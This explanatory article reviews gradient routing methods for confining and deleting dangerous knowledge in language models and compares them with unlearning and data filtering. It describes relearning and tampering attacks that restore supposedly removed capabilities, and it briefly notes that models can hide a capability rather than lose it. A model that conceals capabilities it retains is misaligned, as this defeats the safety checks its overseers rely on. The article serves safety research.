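# Gradient routing as a reply to doubts that dangerous capabilities can be removed from AI models

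## Why do researchers doubt that a dangerous capability can be removed?

Gradient routing is a way of training a neural network so that what it learns from chosen data ends up in a chosen part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method. A developer can use it for safety by confining knowledge that could help build a weapon to one region of a language model, then deleting that region. Most earlier methods try to delete such knowledge after training, and it tends to come back because of how language models learn.

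A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training scores these predictions with a loss, usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and about 2.3 when it is one tenth. The average loss over many documents on a subject is a rough measure of the model's knowledge of that subject, with a higher loss indicating less knowledge.

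The gradient of the loss tells the training program, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would change if that parameter rose a little. The program then moves all parameters $\theta$ a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L,$$

and repeats this many thousands of times. Pretraining is the long first run, over an enormous mass of text, and it supplies most of what the model knows. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a much smaller and more selective dataset, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. In ordinary training each document nudges almost every parameter, so nobody can point afterwards to the parameters that hold virology.

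### Unlearning after training

Post-hoc unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses some knowledge or ability. It needs two collections of text: forget data, which represents the knowledge to remove, and retain data, on which the model must still perform well. Its advantage over refusal training is that if the knowledge is gone, a user who tricks the model out of refusing still cannot get it.

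Much of the later literature measures itself against one method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who also wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical security as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. RMU works on activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes from a text and hands to the next layer. It fine-tunes the model so that, at one chosen layer, the activations for forget data move towards a meaningless target, while those for retain data stay where they were:

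$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \, \| h(x) - c\,u \|^2 \; + \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \, \| h(x) - h_0(x) \|^2 .$$

Here $h$ denotes the activations of the model being modified, and $h_0$ those of a frozen copy of the original. The vector $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets how far to push the activations, and $\alpha$ weighs preservation against damage. Later layers then receive noise whenever the text is about the forbidden subject. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives this newer form of the method. Li and colleagues first called it CUT and pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance.

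The method does change the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues used the early version to lower the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They also checked whether the knowledge was still there. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the model's activations, did little better than chance, and an automated search found no prompts that broke the protection. They took this as evidence that the method did more than mask the knowledge, but later tests have cast doubt on that interpretation.

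### Hidden or gone

When a model answers a question wrongly after unlearning, the information may be gone from its parameters, or it may still be there but blocked from reaching the output by a small change. Questions alone can't distinguish these cases. A relearning test can better distinguish them. Researchers train the model again on some of the data it was meant to forget and measure how fast the ability returns. It should return faster if the knowledge is still there, because training only has to undo the block.

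In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran what may be the cleanest demonstration that a model can retain a capability that no longer shows in its outputs. They pretrained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly on both languages, as if it had never seen Korean. Yet when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model recovered far faster than the oracle learned. A randomly initialised network trained to match the same oracle was about as slow as the oracle, so the head start must have come from the bilingual model's old parameters. The same thing happened with a model that was supposed to lose multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

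Relearning speed is hard to interpret without an oracle to compare with, because it is unclear how many steps should count as fast. Retraining on forget data may also teach the facts again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to avoid both problems. Their standard for removal is strict. If unlearning has removed an answer that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the final weights should contain no information about which year was true. Formally, the mutual information between the answer $Y$ and the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ should be zero: $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$.

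Nobody can compute that quantity directly for a large model, so researchers approximate it. They collect facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and split them into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They apply the unlearning method to both sets, then retrain the model on $T$ only, as an attacker would, and test it on $V$. Because the facts in $T$ do not help the model guess those in $V$, any accuracy it regains on $V$ must come from information that unlearning left in the weights.

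Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3. They tried three unlearning methods. One raises the loss on forget data while lowering it on retain data, another trains the model on wrong answers, and the third is RMU. They used settings that lowered accuracy on retain data by no more than 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, models unlearned with any of the three methods recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Harsher settings did not help much, since retraining still recovered the dates when RMU was strong enough to lower retain accuracy to 25%.

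Deeb and Roger got a different result on one of their datasets. They fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then unlearned them, and two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. They suspect that the network stores facts from fine-tuning more superficially, in which case tests that use such facts would overstate how well unlearning methods work.

If accuracy on $V$ returns after retraining on $T$, the facts were hidden, but accuracy that stays low does not show that they are gone. If a method hid each fact separately, retraining on $T$ might recover only the facts in $T$. The test also does not suit skills like programming, which do not divide into independent pieces.

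In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) approached the question from the attacker's side and came to much the same view, that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge. A 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, still ranks their test as the most comprehensive of its kind.

### Do newer methods do better?

The doubts raised in 2024 still apply to most unlearning methods, because models can recover what they were made to forget. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods and found that very brief fine-tuning could undo even the best. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) starts from models that score 0% on the forgotten facts. Retraining them on a tenth of those facts raised accuracy on the rest to above 60% in the worst case. *BLADE* (2026)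 proposes a method that outperforms its rivals on ordinary measures, but reports that it is also vulnerable to retraining on the data the model was meant to forget. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), forgotten facts came back without any new information, and questions that chain several facts together often drew them out more easily than direct questions.

The exception worth taking seriously comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, who put newer methods through Deeb and Roger's test. They begin with a diagnosis. Activations vary a great deal along a few "dominant" directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along a long tail of minor ones. Standard unlearning mostly moves activations along the dominant directions, and retraining easily moves them back. Their simplified analysis puts the share of the change that retraining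 reverses along direction $k$ at about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r},$$

with $\sigma_k^2$ the variance along that direction, $T_r$ the number of retraining steps and $c$ a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), strips the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss so that the change falls on the minor ones.

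It works best on top of two other recent techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the layers thought to store facts away from their original values, and CIR removes the dominant directions from each parameter update. The figures below are percentages of correct answers on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 64.0 on the biology questions and 57.6 on the cybersecurity ones before unlearning.

| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | Cyber, unlearned | Cyber, retrained |
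|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The result in the last row is a real advance. RMU also lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost 20 points in the biology runs, while the full combination lowered it by less than one. It is harder to say whether the knowledge is gone. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor directions as carrying information specific to single examples, and Deeb and Roger expected their test to miss hidden knowledge if a method hid each fact in its own place. The doubt about removal therefore still holds for the standard methods, but it is an open question whether it holds for the newest.

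### Leaving the data out

The obvious alternative is data filtering, which keeps the forget data out of training. Researchers commonly treat it as the standard for removal because a model that was never trained on the information can't retain it in hidden form. The oracle in Lee and colleagues' experiment is a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

Data filtering holds up well in models of a more realistic size. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers note that this is not much training in absolute terms, and suspect that an attacker would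 find good data harder to get than computing time.

But a filter needs labels: something has to decide, for hundreds of millions of documents, which ones are dangerous. The simplest filter in *Deep Ignorance* is a list of 6,178 technical terms, and it discards any document that contains at least two of them. On a labelled test set it had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, quote these figures as those of a classifier. They belong to the word list, not to the trained text classifier that O'Brien and colleagues also built.)

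Precision is the share of flagged documents that are dangerous. Of every 100 documents the list flags, 44 are dangerous and 56 are harmless. Recall is the share of dangerous documents that the list catches, which is 98 of every 100. Catching those 98 means flagging about 223 documents and throwing away about 125 harmless ones. This waste is not very surprising, since the list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

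The list removed 8.42% of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents, or about 35 million. It is unknown how many of those were dangerous. Dangerous documents made up about 36% of the test set and are surely much rarer on the web, which would make the list less precise there. But the test set's harmless documents were also unusually hard to tell apart from dangerous ones, which would have the opposite effect. One result suggests that many of the removed documents were harmless. When O'Brien and colleagues ran their trained classifier on the documents the list had flagged, and discarded only those scoring above 0.5, the share removed fell to 0.94%. The over-filtering lowered the average score on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

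The documents that a filter misses are the greater worry. Larger models learn more from fewer examples, so Shilov and colleagues fear that even a little mislabelled text could produce a dangerous capability. The 98% figure may also be too high, because most of the labelled documents were scientific papers or rewritings of them, and a forum post on the same subject may use none of the listed terms. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that removing single tokens instead of whole documents works with imperfect labels and becomes more effective with scale. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also finds that filtering scales well. Bad labels look like a smaller obstacle than they did in 2024, but nobody has shown how many dangerous documents a filter can miss before a frontier model learns the capability.

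Researchers have four main doubts, and a method can resolve one without resolving the others. First, a method may only suppress a capability instead of removing it, a criticism made of post-hoc unlearning that largely doesn't apply to filtering. Second, labels may miss dangerous data, which is a problem for filtering and any other method that has to be told what to remove. Third, dangerous and useful knowledge overlap, so removing one may damage the other. Fourth, a user can supply the missing knowledge again, for instance by pasting it into the prompt.

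## How does gradient routing put a capability where it can be deleted?

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted capability, but controls which parameters learn it. In a 2024 talk on *Gradient Routing*, Alexander Matt Turner, who supervised the work, contrasted this with penalising a model whenever it shows the capability, which can teach the model to stop showing the capability while still keeping it. With gradient routing, the developer chooses the parameters before training starts, so nobody has to search for the capability afterwards. That search seems to be very hard. When other researchers removed the neurons that appeared to hold a concept from trained models, the models quickly relearned it.

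### Masking the gradient

A training program finds the gradient by working backwards from the loss, an algorithm known as backpropagation. Think of the network as a graph in which each node $v$ is a small computation, and the children of $v$ are the computations that use its output. To find how much the loss $L$ depends on $v$, the program takes each child $u$, multiplies how much the loss depends on $u$ by how much $u$ depends on $v$, and adds up the results. *Gradient Routing* puts a weight $\alpha$ on every term of that sum:

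$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{child}(v)} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)} \; \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u} \; \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th training example, and the tilde marks a derivative that the weights $\alpha$ may have altered. If $\alpha = 1$ everywhere, this is ordinary backpropagation. Setting $\alpha = 0$ on a connection stops any learning signal from passing back through it. A value between 0 and 1 weakens the signal, and a negative value reverses it, so that training changes the parameters behind that connection in ways that worsen the prediction.

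The superscript $i$ means that the weights can differ from one example to the next, so a virology paper and a recipe can train different parts of the same network. In practice, developers usually choose one set of weights for forget data and another for retain data, and apply them at a few layers.

The weights act only on the way back. In the forward pass, when the network computes its prediction, every part contributes as usual. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, one line per layer is enough:

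```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The variable `act` holds the layer's output. The function `detach()` returns the same numbers but marks them as constants, so no gradient flows through them. The two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask is, so the prediction doesn't change. But the derivative of the line with respect to `act` is `mask`, so the same line works for masks of 0 and 1, fractions, and negative values.

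### An example with two weights

Suppose a model's output is $(r + f)x$, where the developer plans to delete the weight $f$ and keep the weight $r$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{output} - y)^2$, and the only fact to learn is that $y = 1$ when $x = 1$. Both weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The gradient for either weight is the output minus 1, so each step raises any weight that is allowed to learn by half of the remaining error.

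In ordinary training, one step takes both weights to 0.5. The output is then correct, but deleting $f$ leaves an output of 0.5, or half the ability. If the developer routes the example to $f$ alone, $f$ goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on towards 1 while $r$ stays at 0, so deleting $f$ removes the whole ability.

Suppose the same fact appears in an unlabelled document when $f$ has reached 0.75. Both weights learn from it, but the error is only 0.25, so $r$ rises to 0.125 and $f$ to 0.875. The output is then 1, and further unlabelled copies have no effect. Under data filtering there is no $f$, so the same missed document would raise $r$ to 0.5. Repeated copies would take it towards 1, so $r$ would learn the whole fact.

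This is the idea behind absorption, the hypothesis that a network also learns unlabelled forget data mostly in the part where it learned the labelled data. The arithmetic illustrates the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a real network has far more ways to divide up what it learns. The result also depends on $f$ having learned first. If the unlabelled document arrives at the start, $r$ and $f$ both go to 0.5, the error falls to zero, and no later routing moves $r$'s half into $f$.

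### Expand, Route, Ablate

*Gradient Routing* turns the idea into a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). The researchers developed it on a 28-million-parameter model that they trained on simple children's stories. The forget data was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the total.

The researchers first added 64 randomly initialised neurons to the MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each of the first five of the model's eight layers. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, while the attention part moves information between tokens. They chose MLPs because earlier work had found signs that facts are stored there. When they tried attention heads instead, deletion reduced performance on retain data more.

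The model then trained from scratch on all the stories, with routing applied. On a retain story, every parameter learned normally. On a forget story, the new neurons also learned at the full rate, but $\alpha$ for the original neurons in those five layers depended on the token. The word "tree" appeared only in forget stories, so its $\alpha$ was −0.75, which made the original neurons worse at predicting it. "Bird" was about four times as common in forget stories as in retain stories, and its $\alpha$ works out to about 0.27. "Water" was more common in retain stories and kept an $\alpha$ close to 1.

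Finally, the researchers deleted the new neurons and fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories to repair the damage, usually for no more than two steps. They also trained a control model with the same extra neurons but no routing. Deleting the control model's extra neurons made almost no difference, so the effect of deletion in the routed model came from the routing.

The negative weights train the original neurons to predict anything other than "tree" while the new neurons learn to predict it. Deleting the new neurons might therefore just leave a model that avoids certain words. To check for this "tug of war", the researchers compared ERA models with models that had never seen a forget story. The ERA models did worse on the forget tokens that were not routed and better on those that were, which is the opposite of what simple word avoidance would produce. The researchers describe these measurements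 as preliminary and the learning dynamics in general as an open question.

Masking gradients doesn't guarantee a clean separation, either. In another experiment, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then redraws it, on handwritten digits. They routed 0 to 4 into one half of the code and 5 to 9 into the other. A fresh decoder given only the second half redrew 5 to 9 with an average error of 0.08 and 0 to 4 with an error of 0.32. The split worked, but only when they also penalised large values in the code. An ordinary autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9, without the penalty, produced codes from which a decoder could redraw 0 to 4 just as well. A network that learns to encode some digits can mostly encode the rest. Routing can therefore isolate only what the rest of the network wouldn't learn from the retain data anyway.

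### Absorption

The two-weight example treats one fact as if it always appeared in the same form. Real forget data is more varied, and labels may cover only some of it. *Gradient Routing* proposes that absorption then happens in three steps:

1. Routing the labelled data creates features in the chosen region that are useful for a broader task than the labelled examples alone.
2. Those features also contribute to predictions on related data that was not routed, and reduce the errors there.
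3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

In one demonstration, the researchers routed a single word in a model with 303 million parameters. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to the residual stream, a long list of numbers whose individual entries usually have no clear meaning. Wherever the next token was "California", the researchers set the gradients to zero in layers 6 to 18 on every entry but one. After training, they checked which tokens aligned most closely with that entry. "California" came first, followed by others including "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. They could make the model write about California by changing that one number as it ran.

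This is good evidence that routing a narrow label can organise a broader concept, but weaker evidence for absorption. Language models tend to give related words similar vectors, so tying "California" to one entry would probably pull "Oregon" towards it even without absorption. The experiment also doesn't test whether the rest of the network failed to learn about California, which is necessary for deletion to work.

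A comparison with DEMix, a modular design from 2021, shows why the forward pass matters. DEMix replaces each MLP with several experts, one for each domain, and runs only the expert that matches the text's label. It therefore localises both computation and learning, whereas gradient routing localises only learning. The researchers' version had a retain expert and a forget expert, and it sent unlabelled forget stories to the retain expert. The forget expert may already have learned all about trees, but it did not run on these stories and so could not reduce the error. In the example, the output for an unlabelled document is $rx$ instead of $(r+f)x$, so the error is still 1 however much $f$ has learned, and $r$ learns the fact in full. When any of the forget stories lacked labels, deleting DEMix's forget expert failed to remove the capability.

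### SGTM: masking parameters

ERA has a leak. An MLP works in two stages,

$$h = g(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \text{out} = W_2 h + b_2,$$

where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function and $h$ holds the activations of the neurons. ERA's mask sits on $h$. The training program works backwards, so it reaches $W_2$ before it reaches the mask. The gradient for $W_2$ is $(\partial L/\partial\,\text{out})\,h^\top$, which doesn't contain the mask at all. Forget data therefore goes on training the outgoing weights of the original neurons, and these survive deletion. The layers where ERA applies no mask learn from forget data too.

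Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), by Shilov and colleagues, masks the gradients of parameters instead. It computes all gradients normally, then zeroes those of protected parameters just before the update. This closes the leak through $W_2$. It also avoids distorting what earlier parameters learn, which masking activations does by blocking gradients from passing back through the masked neurons.

SGTM reserves a small part of every layer for forget data. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget data, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons. Training then treats three groups of data differently:

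| Data | Forward pass | Forget parameters | Retain parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | whole network | learn | do not learn |
| Unlabelled data | whole network | learn | learn |
| Labelled retain data | forget parameters set to zero | do not learn | learn |

The last row prepares the model for deletion by training it to predict ordinary text without the forget parameters. This rule could not apply to all supposedly harmless text, because the retain parameters would then have to learn any forget data mixed in with it, as in DEMix, while the forget parameters were switched off. Shilov and colleagues therefore label only some of the retain data, for example a quarter of the English stories, and leave the rest in the unlabelled group.

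### GRAM: one module for each domain

ERA and SGTM, as described so far, divide a model into a part to keep and a part to delete. Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), the method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, allows several removable parts, so that a developer could give a virologist access to virology and nobody else. Each layer has a large core MLP that always runs and one small module for each sensitive domain. The layer adds their outputs together:

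$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

$E_1$ is the core, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. In a model with 800 million parameters, the researchers used modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models.

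Which parts of the model run and learn from a batch of training text depends on the batch's label. If the text comes from a sensitive domain, the core and that domain's module both run. The module always learns from the batch, and the core and other shared parameters learn from it with probability $p_{as}$ ("auxiliary spread"). If the text is general, the core always learns, and with probability $p_{cr}$ ("core robustness") one randomly chosen module runs and learns alongside it. If the label is missing, the core and all the modules run and learn.

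It may seem odd to let dangerous text train the core on purpose, but the researchers set $p_{as}$ to 0.5 in their realistic experiments. Tests on a small set of synthetic stories show the trade-off. The researchers scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would be needed to reach the same loss. As $p_{as}$ rose from 0 to 1, the score on domains whose module was on improved from 0.88 to 1.04. On domains whose module was off, it also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, so deletion removed less. (Even the lower figure is far from zero, presumably because most of what it takes to predict a story on a forbidden topic is ordinary English.)

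The other probability, $p_{cr}$, keeps the core usable with any combination of modules. With $p_{cr}$ at 0, the score on general text was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never trained on general text. Intermediate values brought both scores to about 0.93. At 1, the score with every module off fell to 0.79, because the core had come to depend on having some module on.

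### How good is the evidence for absorption?

Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption directly. They gave new English and Spanish stories to the bilingual model trained with perfect labels, with all masking switched off. For each story they measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the parameters, $\|\nabla_\theta\| / \|\theta\|$. Even without masking, Spanish stories mostly affected the forget parameters and English stories mostly affected the retain parameters. The forget parameters also had much larger relative gradients for Spanish than for English.

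The result is weaker for the retain parameters, and it matters more for safety there because those parameters survive deletion. Spanish text changed them almost as much as English text did. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of an update may matter as well as its size, which is plausible but untested. They also took their measurements on a model that had finished training, so the results don't cover early training, when the forget parameters have learned little and absorption should be weakest, as in the two-weight example.

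Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) did not see the same pattern in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, which applies gradient routing to bad behaviour that a model picks up in reinforcement learning. They report that in exploratory runs on toy tasks, gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the removable part and the rest. They give no figures for those runs, and the setting is quite different, so this is more a reason for caution than a refutation. They also call their own evidence for absorption weak.

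Ward and colleagues also distinguish inoculation from absorption, which makes the disagreement easier to interpret. In inoculation, the removable part already predicts an unlabelled example well, so little error is left and every parameter gets a small update. They reserve "absorption" for cases where the removable part takes a larger share of whatever update remains. By that definition, the two-weight example shows only inoculation, because $r$ and $f$ each rose by 0.125. The increase in $r$ was small because little error remained.

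A slightly more realistic example shows how the shares could become unequal. A neuron has an input weight and an output weight, and the gradient for each is proportional to the other. Suppose both weights are 0.9 in a removable neuron and 0.1 in a permanent one. The same error then produces a gradient nine times as large in the removable neuron. Comparing gradients across the network tests for this inequality. Weak separation in that comparison therefore counts against absorption in the narrow sense, but it is little evidence for or against inoculation, which could keep a capability out of the permanent parameters by itself.

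*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* suggests that absorption is the likely reason GRAM copes well with missing labels, but lists as a limitation that this explanation hasn't been directly investigated. For now, the results after deletion are better evidence than the gradients. Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the total, and then deleted the forget parameters. The remaining model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leak of less than 1%. The true leak may be somewhat larger, because this measurement omits a correction they use elsewhere for artificially high losses after deletion.

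## Does the capability stay gone after deletion?

Shilov and colleagues measured a leak of less than 1% straight after deletion, when post-hoc unlearning often looks successful too. Retraining the model on forget data is a harder test, especially when compared with retraining a filtered model that never saw the data. Gradient routing can do better than filtering only when some labels are missing, because if every forget document has a label, filtering removes them all.

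### ERA on children's stories

*Gradient Routing* compared ERA with data filtering and RMU on the 28-million-parameter story model, with stories about trees as the forget data. After applying each method, the researchers retrained the model on 64 forget stories and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other forget stories. They repeated this with different shares of the forget stories labelled, treating the unlabelled ones as retain data, and trained at least five models for each setting.

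When every forget story had a label, RMU produced the highest forget loss before retraining, but retraining undid most of the effect. Filtering was the most robust to retraining. After retraining, ERA had a higher forget loss than RMU, partly because it had made the model worse in general. After a correction for that damage, ERA was no more robust than RMU. This is disappointing because ERA was meant to improve on post-hoc unlearning. Applying RMU on top of ERA worked better than either method alone.

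When labels were missing, ERA instead raised the forget loss more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. But it also raised the loss on retain stories, and this loss rose further as the researchers routed more data.

Writing samples from versions of the models trained on four times as many stories illustrate the damage. When a story opened with a big oak tree, the filtered model, which had learned to tell stories without trees, continued fluently about a character called Bob who goes to a shop for thread. The ERA model's continuations were barely grammatical, and it still wrote sentences that needed the word "tree". Even in a story about a kind girl named Lily, it wrote that they found a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy".

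### The dispute over virology

The researchers also tried the approach on a 700-million-parameter model. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus half of the biology forget data from the WMDP benchmark. They labelled only 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers.

Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on the biology text and by 1.94 nats on general web text, so at first it did more harm to the ability the researchers wanted to keep. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text, then retrained it for 20 steps on two biology documents. Afterward, the loss was 0.182 nats higher than before deletion on other biology text and 0.032 nats higher on general text. The biology increase means the model typically gave the correct token a probability about 17%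 lower than before. Excluding the 20 routed tokens only reduced that increase to 0.171 nats, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in biology text.

A reader objected that the two kinds of retraining were unequal. Performance on general text had recovered over 32 large batches of varied documents, about 4 million tokens, while the biology retraining repeatedly used the same two documents. Performance on biology might have recovered less simply because its retraining was weaker.

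The researchers accepted the criticism and repeated the test, retraining on the original training mixture, which contains both kinds of text. They did this 12 times with different data. The loss on general text returned almost to its level before deletion, while the loss on biology stayed about 0.1 nats above its own. They replied that they had updated the paper, but the submission history of *Gradient Routing* lists no version after 29 November 2024, a week before they posted the summary that drew the objection. The November version has the original figures.

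The rerun deals with the objection fairly well, and a gap of 0.1 nats is some evidence that the deleted neurons held more virology than general knowledge. But it is weak evidence that the virology was gone, because an attacker would retrain on biology alone, not on mostly general text. The researchers also gave no results for a filtered model or an RMU model of the same size, so it is hard to know whether 0.1 nats is a lot.

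### How much Spanish leaked into SGTM's retain parameters?

The SGTM experiments have better comparisons. In the 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, SGTM removed no more Spanish than filtering did when every Spanish story was labelled. With just 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model, and almost as bad as a model trained with a perfect filter. It was also slightly worse at English, about as good as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through training. But when Shilov and colleagues compared checkpoints with the same English loss, the SGTM model still had the higher Spanish loss.

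A loss on its own doesn't reveal how much the model learned from the stories that escaped labelling. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a series of ordinary models on all the English and increasing amounts of Spanish, and plotted the Spanish loss against the number of Spanish tokens. For any SGTM model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to do equally well. They define leakage as

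$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same Spanish loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM training data}}.$$

Leakage is about 0.007 for the run with a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. A filtered model has a leakage of 1 by definition, because it learns normally from every missed token.

Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues find this trend encouraging, since larger models might otherwise need ever more accurate labels. However, leakage is a proportion, and the larger models trained on more text, so lower leakage doesn't necessarily mean that a larger model learned less Spanish in total from the unlabelled stories.

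### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues ran their relearning test on a more realistic problem. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. An automatic classifier assigned each article a single topic, so an article labeled as medicine could contain a lot of biology without counting as biology. The labels were therefore imperfect, although the researchers hadn't deliberately removed any.

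The experiment compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Straight after deletion, the SGTM model predicted biology about as well as an ordinary model would after 1% of its training. The filtered models matched an ordinary model at 4% to 5% of its training. A token-by-token check showed that SGTM had raised the loss broadly across biology text, not just on a few words that the model could no longer produce.

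The researchers then retrained every parameter of each model on equal amounts of biology and other text, until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Method | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The SGTM model needed the equivalent of two thirds of the training set's roughly 137 million biology tokens to catch up. By this test, the model's biology capability after deletion was about what it would have been without training on the biology articles.

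Another possible explanation is that the SGTM model was slightly worse than the filtered models on general knowledge, and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues ran the same retraining on checkpoints from earlier in the filtered models' training. They picked checkpoints whose loss on general knowledge was about the same as the SGTM model's, or slightly higher.

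SGTM then took about as many steps as the weak filter, and stayed ahead of the strict filter for only about the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore doesn't explain most of its robustness. But the SGTM model's biology loss initially fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, until the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that SGTM removed some of the biology only superficially. The weak filter is probably the fair comparison for SGTM, because it removed the same labelled articles.

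The sevenfold advantage over RMU is large, but RMU is now fairly easy to beat. The comparison doesn't include the newer unlearning methods that held up much better than RMU in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

### GRAM with full labels

The GRAM results are compute ratios, not losses, because the same difference in loss can mean very different things. Early in training, a model's loss falls quickly, and later a small improvement takes a great deal of computation. To calculate the ratio for each domain in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the researchers fit a curve $L(s)$ to the loss of an ordinary model after $s$ training steps, then read the curve backwards:

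$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the model being tested})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}.$$

Suppose an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, reaching a loss of 2.8 on virology at step 6,000 and 2.5 at the end. If a model without its virology module has a loss of 2.8, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6 (6,000/10,000). A ratio above 1 means the model does better than the ordinary one. On removed domains, a lower ratio is better, but even a perfectly filtered model's ratio stays well above 0, so that ratio is the target.

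The researchers compared GRAM with filtering and two other methods, MaxEnt and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when it reads forget data. LoRA leaves the finished model's parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer numbers. In this experiment, the researchers trained the base model only on general data, then trained a separate adapter for each sensitive domain.

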